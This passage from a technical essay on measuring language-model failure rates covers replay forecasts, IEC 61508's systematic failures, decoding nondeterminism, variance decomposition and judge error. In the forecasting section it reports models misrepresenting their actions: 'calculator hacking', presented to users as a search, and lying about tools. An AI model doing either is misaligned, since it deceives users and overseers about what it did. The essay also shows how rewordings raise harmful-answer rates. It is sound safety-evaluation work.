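| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The team filed its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released, then improved the replay and filed new ones, still without having looked at the real rates. The table shows the new forecasts.

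Across the releases studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others and even a crude forecast would get much of that right. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 did about as well overall as the replay. But the replay came closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

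Williams and colleagues also compared the replay with OpenAI's usual safety test, which consists of prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases across three releases, a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual test in 7. The software engineers would expect this, since a test built from prompts that caused trouble does not follow the operational profile.

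To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. These prompts came from the right stream, so any remaining gap had to come from differences between the replay and the live service. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Part of the gap arises because a model with web access reads search results that change from day to day, but they mainly suspect the replay software, which differed from the live system and has since been corrected.

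The mix of prompts still mattered. When the team replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent traffic, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The rate of the typical behaviour also varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than between models, although OpenAI was changing its system instructions during the same period. A chatbot's P is therefore an average over a particular period, and an analyst who quotes it should give the dates.

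The forecasts leave out OpenAI's business customers, developers who use the API, and every conversation with an attached file. The same judges also scored both the forecasts and the real traffic, so if they consistently made the same mistake, the two would agree but both would be wrong.

OpenAI puts the method's limit at about 1 failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs at exactly that rate has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 200,000 replayed answers. For rarer failures, the company relies on tests that deliberately provoke them.

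Even for common failures, the method gives only the average failure rate across prompts. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in about 207 of every 100,000 answers. One answer per prompt cannot show whether that rate comes from a few prompts that nearly always produce the lie or from many that rarely do.

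## The view that a model failure is a design fault, and that the randomness can be switched off

Both p(x) and P treat failure as something that happens at a certain rate. Many safety engineers object to this for software. They think a program that does something harmful contains a mistake, and they want the developer to find and correct it instead of estimating how often it causes harm. Someone who takes this view of the refund assistant will add that the harmful answer would have a cause and no probability if the operator made the assistant answer the same way every time, by fixing the seed (the number from which a pseudo-random generator starts) or using greedy decoding.

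### Systematic failures

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, divides failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded. Electropedia, the standards body's online vocabulary, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" (*systematic failure*, 2014). Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation can remove it.

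Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the standard's notes to these definitions. Hardware parts wear out at different speeds, so equipment with many parts fails at a predictable rate. Systematic failures have no such rate, according to the notes, because the events that lead to them cannot easily be predicted, but an engineer can cause one by simulating those events. Examples include mistakes in software design or coding. The standard accordingly has numerical targets for a whole safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, but Ladkin points out that it has none for the software inside.

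A harmful answer from a language model seems to fit the definition of a systematic failure. An engineer who runs the same model again with the same prompt, settings and seed should see the same failure. The model has not worn out, and the failure will remain possible until someone changes the model, its instructions or the software around it. On this argument, the leaf in the refund tree is 0.132 only because the analyst doesn't know the seed, and would be 1 or 0 if they did.

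Safety specialists disagree about whether to extend the rule to machine learning. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), a survey, notes that the standard is not explicit about machine learning, but concludes that its general assumption about software would make every fault in a medical learning system systematic. The survey compares a biased training set to a classical bug. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues instead that an AI system can behave randomly and so adds random failures of its own. One of its suggestions is to allocate part of a system's random-failure allowance to the AI.

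The vote on a third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. According to the summary of changes from IEC (2026), the edition's scope now includes a clarification on artificial intelligence as a "software technology class". If the new edition keeps the assumption that software fails systematically, that assumption would apply to language models.

### The case against software failure rates

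Daniels and Tudor (2022) give the fullest published criticism of using failure rates for software in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers. They address the argument that even a program that fails systematically has a probability of failure on demand, because its inputs arrive unpredictably. They reply that the usual statistics also assume the same chance of success on every run, and that this assumption is false for most programs.

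One of their examples is a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so the program runs correctly that many times and then fails. Just before the failure, the standard calculation would have given a tester 99 percent confidence that the program fails less than once in 14,000 runs. Another of their programs mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a fault and fails the next day. They write that mechanical engineers who want a number for the software in their system are not satisfied with the answer that it is either 1 or 0.

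Daniels and Tudor instead favor the aviation industry's approach, which is to check the development process thoroughly and assign no failure rate. They report that 27,012 commercial jets were in service, and that investigators had not blamed the loss of any aircraft in passenger service on software that failed to meet its requirements. Some accidents happened because the requirements were wrong. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, one contributing factor was a rule that held back the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. Daniels and Tudor therefore want better requirements and mathematical proof that programs meet them. Tudor's company sells a tool for this, and the paper includes a trial in which the tool did well, but the accident record does not depend on that trial.

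Daniels and Tudor's objection applies less to a language model than to most programs, because a frozen model has no counter running from one call to the next. They allow that a constant probability might be warranted for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing between runs. Changes in the environment remain a problem, as they were for the shop in January.

Their remedy is also hard to apply to a language model. Nobody can write down everything a chatbot should and should not say, the way an engineer can write down that refunds stop after thirty days. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, includes the lack of a specification written in advance among the verification problems it covers. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, adds that the techniques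 in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, which is how engineers usually regard a trained model. Statistical evaluation could fill the gap in theory, but Ladkin calls it controversial for safety-related software. An engineer who refuses to estimate a language model's failure probability therefore cannot offer a proof of correctness instead.

A fault can be systematic and still be given a probability. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) suggests forecasting the chance that using the system will activate a systematic fault. It argues that this suits learned components because they very probably still contain some faults, and because systematic faults add to a system's real failure rate even if nobody counts them. Pai similarly enters the sign detector's systematic mistakes in a fault tree as a random basic event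 with a constant probability.

The same reasoning applies to the refund assistant. Its design fault is that the model gives improper refunds a probability of 0.132, and only a change to the model or its instructions will remove that fault. Each draw then determines whether the fault does any harm. Calling the fault "systematic" therefore identifies who has to fix it, but whether a given response fails is still a matter of probability unless the operator removes the draw.

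### Does temperature zero remove the variation?

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether greedy decoding gives a model one fixed verdict per prompt. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, unaltered to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five different seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A prompt "flips" at a given temperature if its five answers do not all get the same label.

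| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Averaged over the models, 19.4 percent of prompts flipped at temperature 1.0 and 7.8 percent at temperature zero. Greedy decoding removed more than half of the flips. But the seed has no effect on greedy decoding, so if the software behaved as its users expect, no prompts would have flipped at temperature zero.

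Part of the variation that remains under greedy decoding comes from the judge. Larsen compared the five greedy answers to each prompt character by character. All five were identical for 643 of the 876 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and for 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge labeled these identical answers inconsistently for 1 of Llama's 643 prompts and 9 of Qwen's 154. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, so its verdicts were also subject to sampling.

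Those nine are a minimum, since Larsen could be sure that the judge had caused a flip only where the texts matched exactly. If the judge was as inconsistent on the rest of Qwen 2.5's prompts, it would account for about 51 of that model's 81 flips, although an extrapolation from nine cases is very rough. The judge appears to have caused few of Llama's flips. About 45 of Llama's prompts flipped, nearly all of them among the 233 whose greedy answers varied in wording, so the verdict changed for about one in five of those 233.

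A flip is not always a change from safe to harmful. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share of prompts that flipped at least once across all 20 answers fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Many of the unstable prompts asked for copyrighted text, a different kind of harm from most of those at the top of a safety engineer's fault tree. However, five answers are too few to expose rare failures. A prompt with a p(x) of 1 percent would flip in only about 5 percent of batches of five.

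Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses because verdicts are steadier there, but steadier verdicts are not necessarily safer. The share of answers that fully complied with the harmful request was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0 percent. Larsen cautions that this may be because answers at high temperature are less coherent and fail to engage with the request.

### Why identical requests get different greedy answers

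The remaining variation comes from the way computers add numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains it. A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each value. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250, and 3.4 is lost. The amount lost depends on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

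Each token's score comes from many such additions. To save time, a graphics chip splits long sums into blocks, adds them up in parallel and combines the results. Servers also process requests from several users in one batch, and the fastest way to split the sums depends on the size of the batch. The scores for one user's prompt can therefore differ slightly according to how many other people are using the service.

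Many engineers had blamed a different cause, the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel cores finish their work. He shows that this order does not affect a language model's output. A chip that repeats a calculation on the same data gives an identical result every time, and a server that received the same set of requests would return identical answers.

Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied for the top score. In the refund example, "No" leads "Yes" by two points, which is too much for a rounding error to reverse. If the scores were 2.0001 and 2.0000, the choice could depend on the server's load. Near ties are more likely in long answers because they involve more choices, and one different token can change the rest of the text.

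He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and version of the chips also change answers at temperature zero. The effect is strongest in models that reason before answering, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

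He's remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. To sum 1,000 elements, for example, the usual software might use four blocks of 250, with the number of blocks depending on the load. He's version always fills blocks of 256, leaving 232 elements for the last. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, using code that He had not heavily optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, have since built on the method.

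So an operator can switch the randomness off, but has to use software of this kind and accept slower answers as well as setting the temperature to zero. Even then, He notes, a different chip or software version may give different results, so an upgrade can change the answers.

### What exact determinism would buy

Suppose the shop does this and also fixes the seed, so that identical prompts always get identical answers. Its website has a refund button that sends the same text for every customer, and 1,000 customers press it on day forty. With ordinary sampling, about 132 get an improper refund, give or take 11. With a fixed seed, either all 1,000 get one or nobody does. If the shop picked the seed without testing it, the chance that all 1,000 do is 13.2 percent, so the expected number of improper refunds is still 132.

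Switching off the randomness does help the shop, because one test now shows what happens to this prompt, whereas before it took thousands of answers to estimate p(x). An engineer can reproduce a reported failure from the log, change the instructions and check that the failure has gone. Sampling makes it harder to reproduce the failure and to check the repair, because the assistant would usually refuse whether or not the instructions had been fixed.

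If the randomness is switched off, a prompt that fails for one user fails for everyone who sends it. Pai describes an equivalent worst case for the sign detector, in which the network misses the sign in every image of a sequence, so checking several images before acting gives no protection. Someone who finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer could also pass it on, knowing it would work every time.

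Fixing the seed does not change the average risk, if we also average over the seeds the operator might have chosen. In System A, every prompt has a 1 percent probability of failure. Fixing the seed turns it into System B, in which about one prompt in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. P is still about 1 percent, but the failures now occur only on particular prompts, which a developer can find and block one by one.

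Greedy decoding is different because it picks the most likely token at each step, so it can raise or lower P. Suppose, as a simplification, that it always produces whichever outcome is more likely under sampling. If nine prompts in ten have a p(x) of 0.1 and the tenth has 0.6, P is 0.15 under sampling. Greedy decoding removes the failures on the first nine and always fails on the tenth, so P falls to 0.10. If the nine instead have a p(x) of 0.01, P is 0.069 under sampling and rises to 0.10 under greedy decoding.

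For most prompts that models have been trained to refuse, p(x) is far below one half, so one would expect greedy decoding to lower the risk. Larsen's compliance rates suggest the opposite, though incoherent answers may explain that. To know the effect on a particular service, an operator has to measure P with and without greedy decoding.

The guarantee also covers only exact repeats of a prompt. If the shop's software puts today's date into the system instructions, every prompt changes at midnight and yesterday's test no longer applies. The analyst still doesn't know whether an untested prompt will produce a failure, and the best available estimate is the average failure rate on similar prompts.

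### The seed and the label

By the test that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen propose, the draw counts as chance only if the analyst's model of the system does not include the seed as a known input. The draw then produces a failure with probability p(x). Someone with the seed could have predicted the harmful answer, so an analyst whose model includes it would find no chance in the draw. Both analysts can be describing the same server correctly.

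He makes the same point about other users' requests to a service. The operator counts those requests as part of the input and so sees a deterministic server, but to a single user who cannot see them, they are "a nondeterministic property of the system".

The appropriate model depends on what the analyst can know at the time. After an incident, an investigator may find the seed in a log and replay the failure. Before an incident, nobody knows the future seeds, which systems often choose to be unpredictable. Ladkin retells a story about the Linux operating system, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up so that the leftover contents can seed its random-number generator. Someone noticed this and wrote code to set that memory to zero, and the generator stopped working effectively. The seed argument therefore does not change the 0.132 figure for a forecast.

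Some experts regard this dependence on the model as a reason to drop the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. A National Academies review of guidance on earthquake hazards called it "undesirable" and questioned whether analysts need to separate the two. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen answer that the distinction matters because an unknown shared by several events makes them dependent on one another.

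With the refund button, for example, if the shop uses a fixed seed it has not tested, the prompt will fail for all 1,000 customers or for none, and the shop does not know which. An analyst who wrongly treated the customers as separate draws would expect about 110 to 155 improper refunds, but the only possible numbers are 0 and 1,000. The probability of an improper refund for any one customer is 0.132 whether the seed is fixed or the draws are separate.

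## How to separate sampling risk from differences between prompts

The refund button's average risk is the same with an untested fixed seed as with separate draws, so an analyst cannot tell from the average alone which kind of system the shop has. To find out, the analyst has to run each prompt several times and compare the variation among answers to the same prompt with the variation between prompts.

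Systems A, B and C all have an average failure probability, P, of 1 percent. In System A, every prompt has the same risk. In System B, one prompt in a hundred always fails and the rest never do. The first version of System C was simplified, with one prompt in ten failing 10 percent of the time. A real system probably has a continuous range of risks, so from here on System C's p(x) follows a Beta(0.09, 8.91) distribution. Beta distributions are a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, and their two parameters, a and b, set the average and the spread. Under this one, 68 percent of prompts have a failure probability below 0.1 percent, and the 2.6 percent with a failure probability above 10 percent cause about 43 percent of all failures.

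All three systems produce about the same number of failures when each prompt is sampled once, but sampling each prompt twice shows how they differ. Of 10,000 prompts, about 1 would fail both times in System A, about 11 in System C and about 100 in System B.

### Splitting the variance

Write Y = 1 if an answer is a failure and Y = 0 if it is not. A yes-or-no outcome with probability q has variance q(1 − q), which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when q is one half. For one answer to a random prompt the probability is P, so the total variance is P(1 − P), or 0.0099 when P is 1 percent. The law of total variance divides such a total into the average variance inside groups and the variance of the groups' averages. If each prompt is a group, then

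$$P(1-P) = \mathbb{E}[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,] + \mathrm{Var}[\,p(x)\,]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over the prompts that the system receives. This is easy to check. The first term on the right equals P − 𝔼[p(x)²], the second equals 𝔼[p(x)²] − P², and the averages of the squares cancel in the sum.

The first term is the within-prompt variance, which comes from sampling. The second is the between-prompt variance, which comes from p(x) differing from prompt to prompt. The intraclass correlation, r, is the between-prompt share of the total:

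$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\,p(x)\,]}{P(1-P)}$$

| System | Within-prompt variance | Between-prompt variance | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| C | 0.00891 | 0.00099 | 0.1 |

The name comes from r also being the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. This means r affects how likely a second answer is to fail if the first one did.

For a Beta distribution the formula is short. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the mean as a/(a + b) and the variance as P(1 − P)/(a + b + 1), and dividing that variance by P(1 − P) leaves

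$$r = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

For System C, r = 1/(0.09 + 8.91 + 1) = 0.1. A Beta distribution with a given P and r has parameters a = P(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − P)(1 − r)/r, which give System C's values of 0.09 and 8.91.

Two systems can have the same P and r and still behave differently. The early sketch of System C has an r of 0.09, almost the same as the Beta version's. But nine in ten prompts in the sketch can never fail, while every prompt in the Beta version can fail, though often with a tiny probability.

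Programming tasks give an idea of the values r takes in practice. For *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times each under two sets of instructions, and had an online judge run the code. They counted successes rather than failures, which does not change r. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 with a median of 0.74, so these models were closer to System B than to System A. On average, a model succeeded every time or failed every time on about four problems in five. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, 0.3, and expect that more randomness in the sampling would raise the within-prompt part.

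NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, describes a pair of tasks much like the running example. A group of models averaged about 83 percent both on questions about small tables of data and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results were more consistent on any one table question than on any one logic question, but varied more from one table question to the next. Because the averages are equal, r must be higher for the tables.

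### Estimating r from repeated answers

The analyst picks n prompts at random from the system's traffic and samples k separate answers to each, with the model and settings fixed. A judge marks every answer, and the analyst records the number of failures, f, for each prompt.

If p(x) follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, the number of failures in k answers follows a beta-binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(f) = \binom{k}{f}\,\frac{B(f+a,\; k-f+b)}{B(a,b)}$$

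The first factor counts the ways of placing f failures among k answers. B is the beta function, which any statistics program can compute. Multiplying these probabilities over all n prompts gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole set of results for given a and b. Software finds the a and b that maximize the likelihood, and these values give the estimates P = a/(a + b) and r = 1/(a + b + 1). When k is 1, the probability of a failure is a/(a + b), so every a and b with the same ratio fits the data equally well, and r cannot be estimated.

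Broadwater and Broadwater's counts for Qwen 2.5 7B allow a rough test of this model. In their short run, with five answers per prompt, 7.5 percent of answers were unsafe and 771 of 5,694 prompts failed at least once. A beta-binomial distribution that reproduces both figures has an r of about 0.63. It predicts that about 1,460 prompts would fail at least once in 150 answers, and 1,554 did in the long run. The fit is good for an extrapolation from 5 answers to 150, though the distribution somewhat underestimates the number of prompts with a small risk.

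Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, warn against skipping the likelihood and fitting a Beta distribution directly to the observed failure rates, because this treats each rate as exact even when it comes from only a few answers. They tested the likelihood method on simulated data with 159 prompts and a known distribution, Beta(0.4, 4), for which r is 0.19. Ten answers per prompt gave much better estimates than five, and fifty did nearly as well as a thousand. The error remaining at fifty answers came from having only 159 prompts, so reducing it would have required more prompts.

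### Why observed rates look too spread out

A simpler method, the one-way variance-components estimate, does not assume a Beta distribution. ("One-way" means that prompts are the only grouping.) Its main step corrects the variance of the observed rates. In this invented trial, the shop sends each of eight messages to its assistant ten times. The failure rate is much higher than 1 percent to keep the table small.

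| Number of messages | Failures in 10 answers | Observed rate | Squared distance from the average rate, 0.1 | Rate × (1 − rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The squared distances for the eight messages add up to 0.14. Dividing by 7, one less than the number of messages, gives a raw variance of 0.02. Some of this spread is due to chance. Even if every message had a true failure probability of 0.1, about a third of them would show no failures in ten answers, and about a quarter would show two or more. The raw variance therefore overestimates the true variance between messages, on average by the within-prompt variance divided by k.

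Zhou and colleagues use the standard correction. Writing $\hat p_i$ for the observed rate of prompt i and $s^2$ for the raw variance of these rates,

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{k}{k-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i), \qquad V = s^2 - \frac{W}{k}, \qquad r = \frac{V}{V+W}$$

W estimates the variance within prompts, and V estimates the variance between prompts. In the table, W is 10/9 × 0.58/8 = 0.0806, so V is 0.02 − 0.0081 = 0.0119 and r is about 0.13. Without subtracting 0.0081, r would be 0.20.

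The error matters more when failures are rare. With ten answers per prompt, sampling randomness alone gives the observed failure rates in System A a variance of 0.0099/10 = 0.00099. This equals the true between-prompt variance of System C, so an analyst who left out the correction would mistake System A for System C. They would also estimate System C's r at 0.19, nearly twice its true value.

The corrected variance can be negative when the prompts hardly differ. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) does when measuring how much an AI agent's moral verdicts depend on the wording of a scenario. This is sensible for a single system, but the average over many estimates will be too high because the rule only ever raises them.

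The beta-binomial and variance-components methods usually agree. *Measured or Real?* (2026) applied both to 15 models' results on 2,365 test questions, and the two values of r differed by less than 0.05 for every model except Llama-3.2-3B, where they differed by 0.12. That model did worse when the prompt included two worked examples, whereas the beta-binomial model assumes that all repeated trials on a question are alike. The methods may agree less well for rare failures, since wrong answers to test questions are much more common than 1 in 100.

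NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, in which each question has its own difficulty. These models can give narrower error margins but require more assumptions. They usually express the spread between questions in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so an analyst has to convert it before comparing it with r as defined here.

### More prompts or more answers?

Suppose the analyst can afford N answers in total, from n prompts with k answers each. The estimate of P is the share of answers that fail, and its variance is

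$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{P(1-P)}{N}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\,r\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which measures the precision lost by sampling the same prompt repeatedly. It is 1 when k is 1 and grows with k unless r is zero. A fixed number of answers therefore gives the most precise estimate of P when each answer is to a different prompt, as *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) proves.

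With one answer to each of 10,000 prompts, the standard error of the estimate is 0.10 percentage points in all three systems. With ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, it is still 0.10 points in System A but rises to 0.14 in System C and 0.31 in System B.

An analyst who treats all 10,000 answers as independent will miss this loss of precision. In Zhou and colleagues' data, with five runs per problem, such an analysis gave error margins about half as wide as they should have been. Zhou and colleagues also calculate that, on a fixed number of problems, even unlimited repetition reduces the variance of the score by a factor of at most 1/r, so for their median model it could narrow the error margin by at most 14 percent.

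All this applies when the prompts are a sample from a larger stream. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. If the shop's software sends only twenty fixed texts, the differences between those texts do not make their average any less certain. Sampling the answers is then the only source of error, and every extra answer reduces it.

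Prompts may also cost more than answers. Someone may have to remove personal details from a real conversation or rebuild the tools that the assistant was using. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and each answer costs $c_a$, the best number of answers per prompt is

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_a}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}}$$

If a prompt costs as much as four answers, the formula gives six answers per prompt for System C. For System B it gives zero, which in practice means one. For System A it has no finite solution, because the prompts are interchangeable and the analyst needs only one.

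An analyst who wants to estimate r needs at least two answers per prompt. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, which estimated r in their data with an average error of about 0.1. Rare failures require more answers per prompt. With two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, about five prompts in System C should fail twice, and one or none in System A. With ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, about 21 prompts in System C and 4 in System A should fail at least twice, which separates the two systems more reliably. A sensible plan is to use part of the budget for repeated answers to estimate r and the rest for single answers to new prompts to estimate P. The repeated part still needs many prompts, because a sample of 100 from System C would contain only two or three of the high-risk prompts that cause 43 percent of its failures, and the estimate of r would depend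 heavily on which ones they were.

### Judges that err at random and judges that err consistently

The calculation so far treats every verdict as correct. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 100, at random. In System B, the prompts that always fail still appear to fail every time, and the others appear to fail 1 percent of the time. The measured P doubles to about 2 percent, and r falls from 1 to about 0.5.

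Suppose instead that the judge makes no random mistakes but flags every answer to one prompt in a hundred, perhaps because the topic sounds dangerous. In System A, those prompts appear to fail every time, and all the others fail 1 percent of the time. The measurements are identical to those from System B with the careless judge, so further sampling can't show which system produced them, and someone has to read the flagged answers to find out.

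Automatic judges seem to make consistent mistakes more often than random ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models classified the same items repeatedly. Among items with the same correct label, the correlation between repeated verdicts on one item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between one and two independent ones. Repeating the question to the same judge therefore removes little of its error, and the remaining error looks like a difference between prompts.

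The measured failure rate also depends on the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model twelve versions of its instructions. The measured rate of harmful answers from one tested model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. Most of the variation across models came from changes in wording alone.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much judge models contributed to score variance on AILuminate, a public AI safety benchmark. Three judges rated 141 answers, each under several versions of the instructions and several temperatures. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7 percent. The wording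 of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5 percent on its own, but its different effects on different judges accounted for 12.4 percent. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings would halve the error of the usual design, which uses one of each. Adding more wordings and eight repeats of every verdict would reduce the error by only another 5 percent, at many times the cost.

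These shares are not comparable with r because they describe the error of an average over many verdicts, in which the random part of each verdict has mostly cancelled out. The study also fixed the answers in advance, so it did not sample from the models under test.

### Does a reworded request count as the same prompt?

People who want the same thing seldom type the same words. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 in all, and estimated the failure probability of each one. The rewordings were not designed to get around safety training, and the estimates for two of the requests show how far wording alone can move the probability of a harmful answer:

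| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| First | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| First | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Second | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Second | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Second | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording would change the probability less. Angell and colleagues checked that the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers after fewer tries. The smallest estimates are too small to confirm by counting harmful answers.

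Wording therefore adds a third layer between the request and the random draw. If several wordings express each request, the law of total variance applies twice:

$$P(1-P) = V_{\text{request}} + V_{\text{wording}} + V_{\text{run}}$$

The first part is the variance in average failure rate between requests, the second is the average variance between wordings of the same request, and the third is the average variance between answers to the same exact prompt.

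Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, provide the data to separate the second part from the third. They gave four models about 400 test questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, and sampled five answers to each wording at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings of a question differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, answers differed 17.2 percent of the time between wordings and 6.6 percent within the same wording.

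Halving those percentages gives the variances, because two independent answers with failure probability q disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance of a single answer. The run variance is therefore 0.033, and the variance from wording and run together is about 0.086, which leaves 0.053 for wording. Wording accounted for about three fifths of the variation within a question in this case.

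Other studies give very different estimates of the share due to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed test questions in ways that left the correct answer unchanged, such as adding typos or extra spaces and paraphrasing. These changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most open-weight models, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper limits, because each version was answered only once, so differences due to sampling were counted as differences due to wording. Messing found a much smaller share on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that *Brittlebench* also uses. The three terms involving prompt wording made up only 2.7 percent of the variance of the average score, while differences between questions made up about 80 percent.

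The gap arises partly because one study measured a single answer and the other an average score. The choice of wordings matters at least as much. Messing left out a fifth version of the MMLU prompt because it omitted the instruction to answer with a letter and many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7 to 70 percent. Any estimate of this share therefore depends on which changes the tester accepts as rewordings.

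It also depends on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) divides the variance in models' creative answers among the prompt, the choice of model and repeated runs. The prompt accounted for 36 percent of the variance in originality, and repeated runs for 11 percent. For the quantity of output, the prompt accounted for 4 percent and repeated runs for 34 percent. An analyst therefore has to estimate r separately for each kind of failure, even when scoring the same set of answers.

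In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten questions from international surveys of values. In 49 of 117 usable combinations of model and question, the combined noise from sampling and wording exceeded the spread between the models. They added the standard deviations of the two sources, which overstates the combined noise if the sources are independent, because then only the variances add.

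So far, a prompt has meant everything the model reads, so each rewording is a separate prompt with its own p(x). The wording variance is then part of the between-prompt variance, and r is the combined share of $V_{\text{request}}$ and $V_{\text{wording}}$. Faghih and colleagues instead treat all wordings of a question as one "inquiry" and measure the share of wordings that the model gets right. The wording variance then falls within each inquiry, and only $V_{\text{request}}$ counts towards r.

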